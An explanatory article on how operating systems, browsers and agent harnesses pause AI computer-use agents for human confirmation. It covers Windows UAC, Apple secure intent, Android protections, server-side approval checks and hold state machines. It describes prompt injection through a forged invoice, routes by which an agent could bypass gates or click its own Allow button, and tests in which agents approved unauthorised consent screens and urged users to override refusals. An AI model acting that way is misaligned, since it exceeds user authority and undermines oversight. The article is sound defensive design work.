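# Consent prompts that pause AI agents: human confirmation of automated input in operating systems

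## How software operates a computer, and where a confirmation can stop it

A consent prompt for an AI agent is a dialog that asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. These agents are programs that use an AI model to choose the steps of a task and carry them out on an ordinary computer or phone, through the same windows and buttons that a person uses. Their clicks, keystrokes, gestures and accessibility commands (commands sent through the interface for assistive software) are automated input, meaning input sent by software instead of by a person at a device. A confirmation gate is the mechanism that stops this input until someone answers the prompt. A hold is the state between the request and the answer, during which the gated input does not reach the application. An answer can also create a grant, which is a recorded permission with a holder, a scope and a lifetime.

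*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent runs. Several of the best-known systems in the sample are coding tools, where the prompt usually concerns a shell command or a file. Agents that press buttons are also reaching consumer devices. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) announced an early Android framework that lets Google's assistant Gemini order food, groceries or a ride by operating installed apps in the background. The user can watch the task and take over at any point, and should get an alert before a purchase.

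### One click, from the mouse to the application

When a person on a Linux desktop clicks "Send" in a mail program, the kernel, the core of the operating system, receives the signal from the mouse and translates it into a standard event format called evdev. In the older window system, X, the kernel passes the event to the X server, which works out which window is under the pointer and forwards the event to the program that owns it. According to the documentation of Wayland, the newer system, the X server often lacks the information to do this properly, because a separate program, the compositor, may have moved, shrunk or rotated the window on screen.

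In Wayland, a single program, the compositor, draws all windows and routes all input. It can therefore use its own record of what is on the screen to find the window at the event's position, then convert that position into one inside the window. The mail program receives the button press with the converted position, finds its "Send" control there, and sends the message.

Input follows much the same path on a Mac. According to Apple's *CGEvent* reference, the device driver creates a low-level event and puts it in the window server's queue. The window server, the macOS counterpart of the compositor, turns it into a "Quartz event", annotates it and sends it to the target process. On Windows, the mouse and keyboard drivers report to the window manager, whose higher levels then check which window is under the pointer.

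### Where software can insert a click of its own

Every major system lets programs join this path partway along, or go round it:

- On Windows, a program calls SendInput, which, as Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* specifies, inserts keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks into the keyboard or mouse input stream.
- On macOS, a program can create an event and post it into the event stream with the call that Apple's *post(tap:)* describes. Apple defines three places for this: where device events enter the window server, where they enter a login session, and where the window server has already annotated them for an application.
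- Also on macOS, a program can use the Accessibility interface to find the element under the pointer, read its properties and trigger the actions it offers, with no pointer event at all.
- On Linux under X, a program sends a request through XTEST, an extension for simulating key, button and pointer events.
- On Linux under Wayland, a program can use *libei*, a library that carries emulated input to the compositor over a separate channel.
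- On Android, an accessibility service can read the screen, press a button by calling performAction on it, or send taps and swipes with dispatchGesture, as Android Developers' *Create an accessibility service* explains.

Few of these routes were designed for AI agents. Drake's *XTEST Extension Protocol* presents XTEST as the minimum needed to test an X server without a human at the keyboard. Apple's *Quartz Event Services* describes event taps, the related facility for watching and altering input, as a way to meet Section 508, the US accessibility rule. Android's accessibility services exist for screen readers, switch controls and voice control. People with disabilities depend on these routes, so an operating system cannot simply close them to keep agents out.

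The receiving application also cannot reliably tell the agent's clicks from the person's. XTEST events propagate, in Drake's words, "just as if the corresponding input device action had occurred". Windows lets programs check the origin of an input message, which can be "hardware" or "injected", but it reports "hardware" for input from programs with the UIAccess attribute, a manifest setting meant for assistive software. A retired Apple guide advised developers that an accessibility action should ideally run the same methods as direct use of the control, so an application that followed this advice would do the same thing in both cases.

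libei is the exception, and a deliberate one. Its channel tells the compositor that the input is emulated and which connection it came from, and the compositor can filter or discard it. The library does not cover everything on a Linux machine, though. A program with write access to the kernel's uinput module, which usually means administrator rights, can create virtual devices that *libei*'s own documentation calls effectively identical to physical ones.

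### The agent loop

An agent uses these routes in a loop, which OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes. The developer's program sends the model a task, and the model returns one or more actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging, pressing a key or taking a screenshot. The program executes them in order and sends back a screenshot of the result, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions. This program is called the harness, and the guide compares it to the hands on the keyboard and mouse. Actuation, in which the agent acts on the computer rather than only observing or planning, happens when the harness executes the actions.

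Where a confirmation can go depends partly on how the harness runs the model's actions. The model may return several actions in one batch, and the harness runs them all before taking the next screenshot, so a check made once per turn could let a harmful click through along with a harmless one. The guide also describes a second kind of harness, which runs a short script written by the model. A script can contain loops and conditions, so the buttons it will press may not be determined until it is running.

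A user might ask an agent to pay a plumber's $480 invoice that arrived by email. The agent opens the mail program, finds the message, opens the attached PDF and reads the amount and account number. It then opens the bank's website, where the user is already signed in, fills in the transfer form and clicks "Pay". The task may take dozens of clicks and keystrokes, but only the last click moves money.

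### Prompt injection

The main argument for putting a person into this loop is the risk of prompt injection, in which someone places text in content an agent reads to change what the agent does. The attack is possible because the user's request and the material on the screen both reach the model as input, and the model has to infer which parts are instructions to follow. OpenAI lists the usual forms: extra instructions in a web page, interface elements that imitate messages from the user or the system, and content that tries to make the agent ignore its earlier instructions. The plumber's PDF might include a line in tiny type telling any agent that the account number has changed, or instructing it to forward the user's last bank statements to an address "for verification". OpenAI's rule is that emails, PDFs and web pages are untrusted and that only direct instructions from the user count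 as permission.

The rule is harder to apply to an invoice than it looks. Wang and colleagues describe a failure they call mis-authorization, in which the user's own wording lets the injected text in. Their example is a request to read a file and follow its instructions. "Pay this invoice" comes close to that, because it leaves the payee, the amount and the account number to the document. A forged invoice can contain a criminal's account number without any injected instruction, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands would then miss it. Knowledge from outside the document, such as who the plumber is and where last year's payment went, might expose the fraud. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that some decisions depend on facts about the user that no model, however capable, can recover from the prompt. That is a better reason for asking a human than any particular weakness of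 current models, although it assumes that the human has the facts and stops to use them.

### Four places where a gate can stand

A confirmation step can be placed in the model itself, the harness, the browser or the operating system, before the model's choice to click "Pay" reaches the bank's server. These places differ in what information is available about the click and in how much a confirmation there can stop.

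The confirmation can be built into the model, through training or an instruction to stop and ask before sending money. OpenAI supplies instructions of this kind for developers to adapt. The model has more context than any other place where a confirmation could go. It has the user's request, the email and a picture of the bank's page, and it can tell a payment button from a search button. But it can withhold only its own actions, and nothing outside it enforces the pause. If the injected text leads the model to treat the payment as already approved, the model won't stop to ask. Wang and colleagues consider written policies that the agent itself interprets "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

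The paper argues that using a second model to judge the first model's actions gives limited protection, because the text that misled the agent may also mislead the judge. It accepts that such judges may suit narrow, structured checks and can filter out clearly safe and clearly dangerous cases. None of the 21 systems it surveys relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe, and the paper treats this as a natural experiment in favour of human participation. The evidence is weaker than that, because it shows only what companies chose to ship, and a prompt is easy to build whether or not it stops attacks.

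A gate in the harness can be ordinary code that runs after the model chooses an action and before the action is carried out. Text in a PDF cannot change the rule that such code applies. The harness has the proposed actions and the latest screenshot, and it can hold or refuse any action it would otherwise carry out. However, a proposed action may be only "click at 812, 540". To identify the target as the "Pay" button, the harness must either analyse the screenshot, probably with another model, or rely on the agent's own description of the action. The gate also covers only actions that pass through the harness, so an agent that can run programs on the machine might bypass it by starting one that calls SendInput directly.

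The browser has better information about the payment. It has the address of the page, the element under the pointer and the contents of the form, so a gate there could show that $480 is about to go from the bank's own site to a given account number, and could hold the submission. A browser gate would not cover what the agent does in separate applications, which may include the user's mail program and PDF reader. It also would not stop a payment made through the bank's desktop application.

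The operating system has the widest reach over input, because a gate in its input path can stop clicks from any program that uses that path, including a harness that an attacker has taken over. But the gate can't determine what a click will do. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* explains that SendInput works at the bottom level of the input stack, as device drivers do, and has no information about what will happen to the input. Higher layers find the window. A gate at those layers could identify the window and the position of the click, but not a payee or amount. An accessibility command provides more information because it targets a particular element, which may have a readable label such as "Pay".

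Identifying the sender can be a problem too. Peter Hutterer, the developer of the libei library, conceded in a 2020 exchange about its design that any information about who is sending the input is unreliable when the application runs outside a sandbox (quoted in Gilg, 2020, *RFC*). Some automated actions also bypass the system's input path. A browser automation tool such as Playwright sends its clicks to the browser over a control connection, so a gate on SendInput or libei could not stop them.

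Of these places, only the operating system can protect the prompt from the agent. A dialog drawn by a harness is an ordinary window, and an agent could press its "Allow" button. Windows can put its own sensitive prompts on a secure desktop, a separate screen that ordinary programs cannot draw on or send input to. These considerations favour using more than one place, with the model or the browser supplying the payment details and the operating system protecting the user's answer from the agent. Android's new framework already divides the work to some extent. The platform provides the automation, the live view and the manual takeover, while McCullough attributes the alert before a purchase to Gemini.

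### What one answer covers

The unit of consent is what a single answer to a prompt covers. Per-application consent lets a named program send automated input until someone withdraws permission. Per-session consent covers one connection or task and expires when it ends. Per-action consent covers one step, such as the click that sends $480 to the plumber.

What a confirmation prompt should cover depends partly on where the confirmation happens. An operating system that receives only an input's sender and position can sensibly prompt the user to let that program control the computer, or to let it do so for now. On Linux desktops, this prompt is usually a dialog shown by a portal, a service through which applications request protected abilities. A prompt to approve a particular payment requires the amount and the payee, which have to come from the model, the harness, the browser or the bank's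 own application.

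## How operating systems keep automated input away from the prompt

An agent that dismisses cookie banners and "Are you sure?" boxes to finish a task may also click "Allow" on an ordinary consent dialog, even when no attacker is involved. To prevent this, the prompt needs a trusted path, a channel between the person and the system that other software can neither imitate nor operate.

### The Windows elevation prompt

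Windows provides a trusted path when a program needs administrator rights. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that Windows creates two access tokens when an administrator signs in. Each token records what the user's programs may do, and one lacks administrative privileges. The desktop runs with this weaker token, as does every program the user starts from it, including an agent's harness, unless the user approves the stronger one.

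Suppose the agent needs a PDF reader to open the plumber's invoice, and it double-clicks an installer:

1. The installer requests the administrator token, and Windows examines the file to find out who published it.
2. Windows switches the screen from the user's desktop to the secure desktop, which shows the user's desktop dimmed with the prompt in front of it.
3. While the prompt is up, only trusted processes running as SYSTEM, the account that Windows uses for its own core services, can run on the secure desktop. The harness runs with the user's privileges, so it can neither draw there nor send clicks there. Pasting from the clipboard doesn't work either.
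4. The user selects Yes or No. A user without administrator rights has to enter an administrator's credentials instead.
5. Windows switches back to the user's desktop. After a Yes, the installer starts with the administrator token, and any program it launches inherits that token without another prompt.

The switch keeps ordinary programs from drawing on the prompt or sending input to it, but it does not pause them. While the prompt is open, a harness that was already running can still exchange messages with the model, upload a file or execute a script. Only the installer has to wait for the answer. Whether the agent also waits while the user decides depends on the harness.

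The secure desktop also protects the user from being tricked. Microsoft's *User Account Control*, the reference page for the secure desktop setting, warns that malware can hide the real mouse pointer and show a fake one away from it, so that the user clicks "Allow" while aiming elsewhere. Ordinary programs can't do this on the secure desktop because they can't draw there, but they can still imitate the whole secure desktop. If the imitation offers only Yes and No, clicking Yes doesn't help the malware, because no real request is attached. An imitation that asks for a password is more dangerous because it may collect the password, although Microsoft notes that this alone doesn't give the malware administrator rights.

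None of this helps with the $480 payment. Sending money from a bank's website doesn't require administrator rights, so Windows never switches to the secure desktop. Only Windows processes can use that desktop, so neither the bank nor the harness can show its own dialog there.

### Integrity levels and the exemption for assistive software

Windows has a second protection, User Interface Privilege Isolation, which also applies on the ordinary desktop. Before Windows Vista, any program on a user's desktop could control any other program's window, according to Project Zero, Google's security research team. Vista introduced integrity levels, which rank processes by level of trust. A web browser may run at low integrity, most programs run at medium, and a program with administrator rights runs at high. User Interface Privilege Isolation prevents a process from sending messages to the windows of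 a higher-level process, or from installing hooks in it to intercept its input. Higher-level processes can still send messages to the windows of lower-level ones.

The elevation prompt runs at a higher integrity level than the user's programs, so an ordinary agent could not press its buttons even if the prompt appeared on the ordinary desktop. But this isolation does not protect programs from others at the same level. The harness, the mail program and the harness's own consent dialog would normally all run at medium integrity, so automated clicks could reach the dialog as easily as the mail program.

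A developer could instead isolate the agent's code from the dialog. Microsoft's notes for a Windows update, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), describe a new form of process isolation meant for coding agents and model-generated code. A policy can restrict what the isolated code can access, including the user interface. This could block one way around a harness gate, in which the agent writes and runs a program that sends its own clicks. The harness would stay outside the container because it still has to operate the mail program, so its code would have to refuse any click on the consent dialog.

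Privilege isolation would also have kept people who depend on screen readers from using administrator programs, because a screen reader with ordinary rights could not read those programs' windows or press buttons in them. Microsoft solved this with UIAccess, the manifest attribute for assistive software. A program with UIAccess can bring any window to the front, control it with SendInput and read input meant for programs at every integrity level.

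Windows doesn't show a consent prompt when it starts a program that requests UIAccess. Google Project Zero explains that some users need assistive software to answer a consent prompt at all. Windows checks the program file instead. According to Microsoft's *Only elevate UIAccess applications that are installed in secure locations*, the file must have a digital signature that the computer can trace to a trusted authority, and it must be in a folder that only administrators can write to, such as Program Files. These checks make it hard for a stray download to obtain UIAccess, but they don't establish that the program is assistive software. A company that sells an AI agent could meet both requirements by signing it and having an administrator install it in Program Files.

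While the secure desktop is on, a UIAccess program on the user's desktop still can't reach the elevation prompt. Three policy settings determine how much of that protection remains:

- "Switch to the secure desktop when prompting for elevation" is on by default. If an administrator turns it off, all elevation prompts appear on the ordinary desktop, where a UIAccess program can press their buttons.
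- "Allow UIAccess applications to prompt for elevation without using the secure desktop" is off by default. Turning it on lets UIAccess programs move prompts for standard users to the ordinary desktop. Prompts for administrators stay as they were.
- "Only elevate UIAccess applications that are installed in secure locations" is on by default. Turning it off removes the folder requirement and leaves the signature check in place.

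Microsoft's *Allow UIAccess applications to prompt for elevation without using the secure desktop* explains that the second setting exists mainly for remote support. When an elevation prompt appears while a support technician is controlling a computer through Windows Remote Assistance, the technician's session pauses until the person at the machine answers. The technician is human, but the clicks arrive through a program, and Windows by default treats them much as it would treat an agent's. The user can tick a box that lets the technician answer such prompts, but ticking it triggers an elevation prompt on the secure desktop, so this decision also goes through the trusted path. If an organisation changes the policy so that its support staff can skip this step, the change applies to every UIAccess program on the affected machines, which could include an agent.

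### Administrator Protection

User Account Control separates a user's ordinary programs from the same user's elevated ones, but both belong to one account and share its files and settings. Microsoft has never promised that the separation will stop a program designed to bypass it. Holdsworth (2024), in *Administrator protection on Windows 11*, called it "more of a defense-in-depth feature" and announced a stronger replacement, Administrator Protection. The replacement was to be a security boundary, which in Microsoft's usage meant that the company committed to fixing any reported security bugs in it.

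In the new design, once the user approves a prompt, Windows creates the administrator token under a hidden account with its own profile, so malware in the user's profile can't tamper with the elevated program through shared settings. Windows destroys the token when that program ends. It also no longer elevates anything silently, and the user has to approve each administrative operation through Windows Hello, the sign-in system that accepts a face, a fingerprint or a PIN.

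The Windows Hello check may matter most for agents, because software that can click a Yes button can approve a prompt itself, but a fingerprint has to come from a person. A PIN is weaker evidence that a person approved, because an agent that has learned it could type it if it ever gained access to the prompt. Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, the feature's documentation, also describes a log that can record which program requested elevation, the outcome and the authentication method the user chose. An administrator could use it to check afterwards what an agent had caused to run.

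The rollout has been slow. Holdsworth wrote in November 2024 that Microsoft aimed to turn the feature on by default "very soon". Microsoft included it in an October 2025 update and then withdrew it. It returned to test versions of Windows in March 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026). Google Project Zero found nine flaws in the feature, five of them connected with UIAccess, and all nine have since been fixed. The general rollout began with the August 2026 update, which left the feature off by default. The update's notes describe it as "not classified as a formal security boundary", which puts it closer in status to User Account Control, the feature it was supposed to improve on.

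### Buttons that software cannot press

Malware that has taken over the Windows kernel can read the secure desktop and answer the prompt on it. Apple and Google have both built confirmations intended to work even then, by connecting a physical control to a part of the device that the main operating system doesn't control.

Apple calls its version secure intent. On an iPhone with Face ID, the user confirms an Apple Pay purchase by pressing the side button twice. According to Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave*, the press travels over a physical link from the button to the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, bypassing the operating system. Apple designed the link so that even software running in the kernel can't fake a press. On devices with Touch ID, a fingerprint scan serves the same purpose. The feature is available on every iPhone since the iPhone X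 and all Macs with Apple's own chips, and Apple still listed it in its security guide in September 2026.

An agent could fill an online shopping basket and reach the Apple Pay request, where it would have to stop. But secure intent protects only the button press. The request itself appears in the normal user interface, so a person using a badly compromised phone might approve something other than what the screen shows. Apple names only two uses for secure intent, Apple Pay and pairing a Touch ID keyboard with a Mac, and the transfer to the plumber through a bank's web page is not one of them.

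Google tried to protect the prompt's text as well. Android Protected Confirmation, available since Android 9 on phones with the right hardware, uses code in the trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that Android can't alter, to display a short message. According to Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, this code produces a cryptographic token when the user approves the message. The phone's key store holds a signing key that works only with such a token, and a remote party such as a bank can check the resulting signature. Android Open Source Project also requires that nothing the kernel controls be able to send a signal on the wire to the confirmation button.

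Of the mechanisms here, this one comes closest to the protection needed in the plumber's invoice example. The bank's application could have the phone display "Pay $480 to J. Marsh, account ending 4471?" on the protected screen, and the bank could refuse the transfer unless the signature matched that text. The agent could prepare the whole transfer but could not produce the signature. The user would still have to notice if 4471 was the wrong account.

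Hardly anyone adopted Android Protected Confirmation. Each manufacturer had to write and maintain its own display code inside the protected area, with no common version to share, and few application developers used the result. Google gave these reasons in Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation*, a code change that marked the low-level interface as obsolete. A later change, preserved in OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid part of the deprecation, describing it as "inadvertent". Google's *ConfirmationPrompt* still documented the developer interface in July 2026, with a warning that the necessary hardware may be missing. As a partial substitute, Google suggests a key that works only after the user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. Far more phones support this, but it doesn't prove what text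 the user saw.

### Obscured taps and accessibility services on Android

In tapjacking, a malicious application draws an overlay on top of another application so that the user taps a confirmation while believing it is something else. A check for automated input would let the tap through because a person made it.

Since version 12, Android has by default blocked taps that pass through another application's untrusted overlay. Google's *Tapjacking* lists exceptions for brief window animations and for applications that the user has allowed to draw over others, where Android blocks the tap only if the layer is at least 80 percent opaque. An application can remove these exceptions for its own buttons by setting Android to discard every tap that arrives through an overlay.

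Android has no default protection against an overlay that leaves the button clear but covers something beside it, such as the amount on a payment screen. The application has to check for partial covering itself and ignore the tap, and Google warns that this can interfere with harmless applications that also draw on top. Since Android 12, an application can instead block other applications' overlays from being drawn over it, according to Google's developer guidance. Android's own critical windows have a similar flag, but Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) found no clear guidelines on when system developers should use it.

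On a phone, an agent would more plausibly use an accessibility service. Android 16 lets a developer mark part of a screen as sensitive with the accessibilityDataSensitive setting. Google's *Enhancing Android security* explains that a service that has not declared itself an accessibility tool can then neither read nor operate that part, while screen readers and other declared tools work as before. Screen elements that already discard obscured taps get this protection automatically. Google's app store rejects apps that falsely declare themselves accessibility tools, and its malware scanner blocks them on users' phones. These checks are stricter than those for UIAccess on Windows, none of which concern the program's purpose.

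If a bank marks its "Pay" button this way, an agent that works as an ordinary accessibility service can't press it, even if the user has agreed to the payment. The user has to take over and press it. This is a stronger safeguard than a confirmation prompt, but it is less convenient. It also depends on each developer using the setting. If an application doesn't use it, any accessibility service that the user has enabled can press its buttons.

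Google has been testing a broader restriction. In March 2026, Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reported that when a user turned on Advanced Protection Mode, the beta blocked every application not classified as an accessibility tool from the accessibility interface. The Hacker News (2026) compared this optional mode to Apple's Lockdown Mode, which also disables some functions for security. The restriction blocks harmless automation tools and custom home screens too, which is a good reason not to impose it on everyone.

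### Consent screens on the web

Many important consent prompts don't come from the operating system. When an accounting service requests access to a user's email account, for example, the email provider shows a web page with an "Approve" button. The operating system treats this page as part of the browser's window, so it doesn't block automated clicks on the button. An agent working in the user's signed-in browser can click it, and the provider receives the approval as if the user had given it.

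*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) reports tests in which browser agents approved such screens when the user's task gave them no authority to do so. In October 2026, Hossen proposed putting the check on the server that receives the approval, without changing the agent or its instructions.

The server holds a list of what the current task authorises, which Hossen calls an authority envelope. For an access request, each entry names the outside application, the user's account and the scope, meaning what the application may do there. For a webhook, the entry is the address to which a service will send an account's future events. The list is complete before the agent loads its first page. When the agent submits an approval, the server rejects it unless the request matches an entry. A task such as "summarise this page" authorises nothing, so its list is empty and every approval fails.

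Hossen tested the gate with agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In 70 runs, the agent submitted a request that the task had not authorised. Agents often tried again after a rejection, and the server rejected all 103 requests. In 73 other runs, the task named the action, and the server let it complete every time. In five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 requested access for the right application to the wrong account. The gate rejected these requests, but a list that named only the application would have allowed them.

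The comparison performed well, but the test gave the server two things that a real service would have to obtain. A real service would have to detect that an agent is driving the session, or else either demand a list from every human visitor or apply no check. It would also have to receive the list from the user's side through a channel that web pages can't write to. Hossen's test server treated every session as an agent's and received a correct list at the start of each run. The program that derived lists from task wording recognised only two fixed sentence patterns. A version for ordinary language would make mistakes, and each one would either block an action the user wanted or allow one they didn't want.

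The gate also makes vague instructions fail. If the user tells an agent to follow a guide's setup steps without giving an address, the gate's list is empty, and the server rejects even a harmless step until the user restates the task with the exact address. Hossen did not test payments, but the same rule would reject "pay this invoice" because the account number comes from the document. The user would have to supply the number, preferably from last year's payment, which is inconvenient but would also catch a forged invoice.

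A user can still approve access on the consent screen after the server rejects the agent's request. In 49 of the 53 runs in which the gate blocked an access approval, the agent told the user in its final report to approve the access as a next step. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision to the user directly. A user who has only the agent's account may go to the consent screen and grant the access, unaware that the server refused it.

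Operating systems may eventually help a service recognise an agent. In August 2026, Windows gained a preview feature that lets authorised components attach an identifier to an agent's process. Windows protects the identifier and passes it on to any program the process starts. If one of these programs signs in through the Windows account manager, the sign-in request includes the identifier. That could meet the first of Hossen's two requirements but not the second, because the identifier doesn't list what the task allows. It also wouldn't help the bank recognise the agent in the plumber's payment as described so far, because the user signed in before the agent started and there is no new sign-in request to carry the identifier.

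## Pausing the agent until the answer arrives

A trusted path keeps an agent from answering its own prompt, but it doesn't make the agent wait for the answer. According to Microsoft's troubleshooting page *UIPI issues with UI and browser automation actions*, if a desktop automation script tries to click or type while the Windows elevation prompt is open, instead of waiting, the step can fail with the error "Some simulated input commands were not sent successfully". A locked desktop or a screen saver can cause the same failure. Microsoft advises users to make sure that no such prompt appears during automation, if necessary by temporarily lowering the User Account Control setting. This keeps the script running but gives up some of the prompt's protection.

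A program could instead wait while the prompt is open. Microsoft's *How can I detect that the system is no longer showing a UAC prompt?* (2020) explains that Windows raises an event when the active desktop changes. The program can then check whether its own desktop is taking input again. A harness could therefore stop clicking when the prompt opens and take a new screenshot when the user's desktop returns. But the event doesn't show whether the user chose Yes or No, and locking the computer also switches desktops, so a confirmation gate needs its own record of each question and the person's answer.

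### The states of a hold

The gate can keep this record as a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few fixed states and can move between them only in specified ways. Six states are enough. While the agent is acting, its input goes through. When it proposes an action that needs consent, the gate moves to waiting. The request then ends as approved, refused, expired (nobody answered in time) or cancelled (the user stopped the whole task). In outline, the gate's code might look like this:

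```
on proposed action A:                  # state = ACTING
    if A needs no consent:
        deliver A
        return

    request = exact copy of A, plus the payee and amount on the page
    state = WAITING                    # reject further actions
    answer = ask the person about request, until the deadline

    if answer is "allow" and the live page matches request:
        state = APPROVED
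        deliver A once
    else if answer is "allow":
        discard A                      # the page changed: ask again
    else if answer is "don't allow":
        state = REFUSED
        discard A
    else if the deadline passed:
        state = EXPIRED
        discard A
    else:                              # the user stopped the task
        state = CANCELLED
        discard A and end the task
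        return

    discard the rest of the batch
    take a new screenshot
    state = ACTING
```

At each transition, the gate also has to deal with the other actions in the batch and with the agent's other tools:

| Transition | Pending action | Input already queued | The agent's other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting to waiting | The gate stores an exact copy and delivers nothing | Later actions in the batch wait too | They stop or continue, depending on the scope of the hold |
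| Waiting to approved | The gate checks the page, then delivers the action once | The gate discards it, because the model chose it from an older screenshot | They resume after a new screenshot |
| Waiting to refused | The gate discards it and informs the model | The gate discards it | They resume, but may not make the same payment by another route |
| Waiting to expired | The gate discards it, and a late "Allow" has no effect | The gate discards it | They resume for work that doesn't depend on the payment |
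| Waiting to cancelled | The gate discards it | The gate discards it | The harness stops them, including scripts and scheduled jobs that the agent started |

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework that pauses personal agents at the tool boundary, the point where the model's choice becomes a call to a tool. The framework stores the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the reason for the call, and sends them to the user, who can approve, refuse or modify the call. If the user refuses, the agent receives a denial message that it can take into account in its next step. Several agents can wait at once because each request has an identifier that directs the answer to the right agent.

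The agent code in Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Google Chrome, has nine states, including "acting", "reflecting" (the interval between batches of actions), "waiting on user" and two paused states in which the user has control of the task's tabs. A waiting task can go straight back to acting, but a paused task can return only to reflecting, and the program that resumes it must then give the agent the latest state of the browser.

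The different treatment makes some sense because the user may have changed anything in those tabs during a pause, while a waiting task normally keeps the user out of them. However, a bank's page can change without anyone touching it, so a task that has waited a minute may need an update just as much as a paused one.

### Input that is already queued

An action that needs consent may be in the middle of a batch. In the sample code in Google's *Computer use* guide for its Gemini models, if the user refuses, the program exits the loop that executes the batch. It skips the later actions but doesn't undo the earlier ones, which have already taken effect.

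After an approval, the gate could discard the rest of the batch or carry on with it. Discarding it requires another call to the model. Chromium carries on, with checks before each action, and clears the queue if one fails or the user stops the task. Carrying on is faster, but its safety depends on how much those checks cover.

The harness may also have sent input that it can't take back. If an ordinary consent dialog takes the keyboard focus while the harness is typing, an Enter keystroke meant for the bank's form could press the dialog's default button. The secure desktop avoids this, but a dialog drawn by the harness doesn't. Google's interface treats pressing and releasing a key as separate actions. If the pause begins between the two, Shift could stay down while the person tries to answer, so the harness should release any key that is still down before it shows the prompt.

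An action may finish during the hold. Chromium has code to withhold the result from the agent until the wait ends, so that the agent doesn't move on early. A comment in the code describes a related bug in its pause function. When the user pauses a task, the browser immediately reports the current action as stopped, but cancelling it may take longer. If the task resumes before the cancellation finishes and the agent sends a new action, the browser may treat the end of the old action as the end of the new one. If the same error occurred with approvals, the system could apply a person's answer to the wrong payment, so there is good reason to give every request an identifier, as SemaClaw does.

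### One action, one agent or the whole machine

The narrowest pause stops only the action that needs approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software in which the agent receives an identifier for the pending approval and can continue with other tasks. The system notifies it when the answer arrives. This way, one risky operation doesn't block the whole session. While the payment waits, the agent could file the plumber's PDF or sort other mail. But it can still use the browser, so it could also edit the payment form or navigate away from it.

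While a Chromium task waits for the user, the browser rejects every new action that the agent sends for that task. This hold applies only to the task's own tabs and to actions that pass through the code that enforces it, so it doesn't stop other programs on the computer.

The widest hold stops all automated input on the machine. Windows does roughly this to ordinary programs while the secure desktop is up, but the person can't use other applications either. A Wayland compositor could discard only the input that arrives through libei, so the physical mouse would keep working. That would also block input from assistive software that uses libei, so the hold would need an exemption like UIAccess, with the same risk that an agent could qualify for it.

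Several kinds of activity can escape a hold on clicks:

- An agent with a shell can run a script that submits the form through the browser's control connection.
- A network call can upload the user's bank statements while the prompt asks only about the $480.
- A timer that the agent set earlier can start a program at second 30, when the agent itself is waiting.
- A second agent in the same browser can change the payee or press "Pay" itself.

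Holding all automated input would stop the second agent's clicks, but might not stop the script, the upload or the timer. Parallel agents can also interfere with each other even when there is no attack. In SemaClaw, agents in a group can share one working folder, so one could replace a file while another waits for permission to send it.

An operating system could withhold these abilities from the start. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which each agent has to declare, before it starts, the files, network addresses and tools it needs and the points where a person must confirm. The system then builds an interface for that agent alone. If the declaration doesn't mention the network, the agent has no network functions to call, and it can't start other programs at all.

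This would close most of the gaps in the list, but the paper leaves open how to build the restricted environment. The design also replaces general access with specific functions such as "send message", so it wouldn't easily accommodate an agent that pays bills by clicking through a bank's website. On present systems, a reasonable hold for the invoice would stop the agent's browser, shell and network tools, along with any other agent that can use the same browser session, but unrelated agents could continue.

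### When the page changes before the answer

An agent always acts on a slightly old picture of the screen. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed the gap between screenshot and click on ten desktop tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 choosing the actions. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Waiting for a person makes it much longer. Suppose that the plumber, J. Marsh, has an account ending in 4471, and that the bank's page reloads its list of saved payees while the prompt is open:

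| Second | Event | Payee on the bank's page | Payee in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | The harness takes a screenshot, and the model starts choosing the next click | J. Marsh, 4471 | No prompt yet |
| 0 | The gate holds the click on "Pay", and the prompt appears | J. Marsh, 4471 | J. Marsh, 4471 |
| 20 | The page reloads the list and selects the first name on it | K. Doyle, 9026 | J. Marsh, 4471 |
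| 45 | The person reads the prompt carefully and approves | K. Doyle, 9026 | J. Marsh, 4471 |

If the harness sends the click now, the $480 goes to K. Doyle. The person made no mistake, and neither did the model when it chose the click. The screenshot is 52 seconds old by then, about eight times the average gap Xu measured.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change that can cause trouble in a browser. The controls may move, so a click lands on a different button. The data may change while the controls stay in place, as happens here. Or something may expire, such as a one-time code, even though the page looks much the same.

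*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if it "commits to exactly the action that executes". In the paper's design, a gateway on a separate machine converts the agent's request into a standard description and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that for practical purposes is unique to that description. The user's phone signs a message that includes this digest. The gateway then executes only the description it stored, and any action that runs under the approval must have the same digest. Each approval works only once and has an expiry time. The paper notes a similar principle in European payment rules, which require the code that authorises a remote payment to depend on the amount and the payee. Changing either makes the code invalid.

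Many agent systems allow an action to change after it has been approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems, could measure this in eight, and found it in four.

It is hard to decide what to put into D for a click. *Agent-First Tool API* stores the complete call and resumes it with "no parameter drift", which works for a payment function whose parameters include the payee and the amount. But if the stored call is only "click at 812, 540", its digest is the same before and after second 20, so the gate would deliver the approved click and the money would go to the wrong payee.

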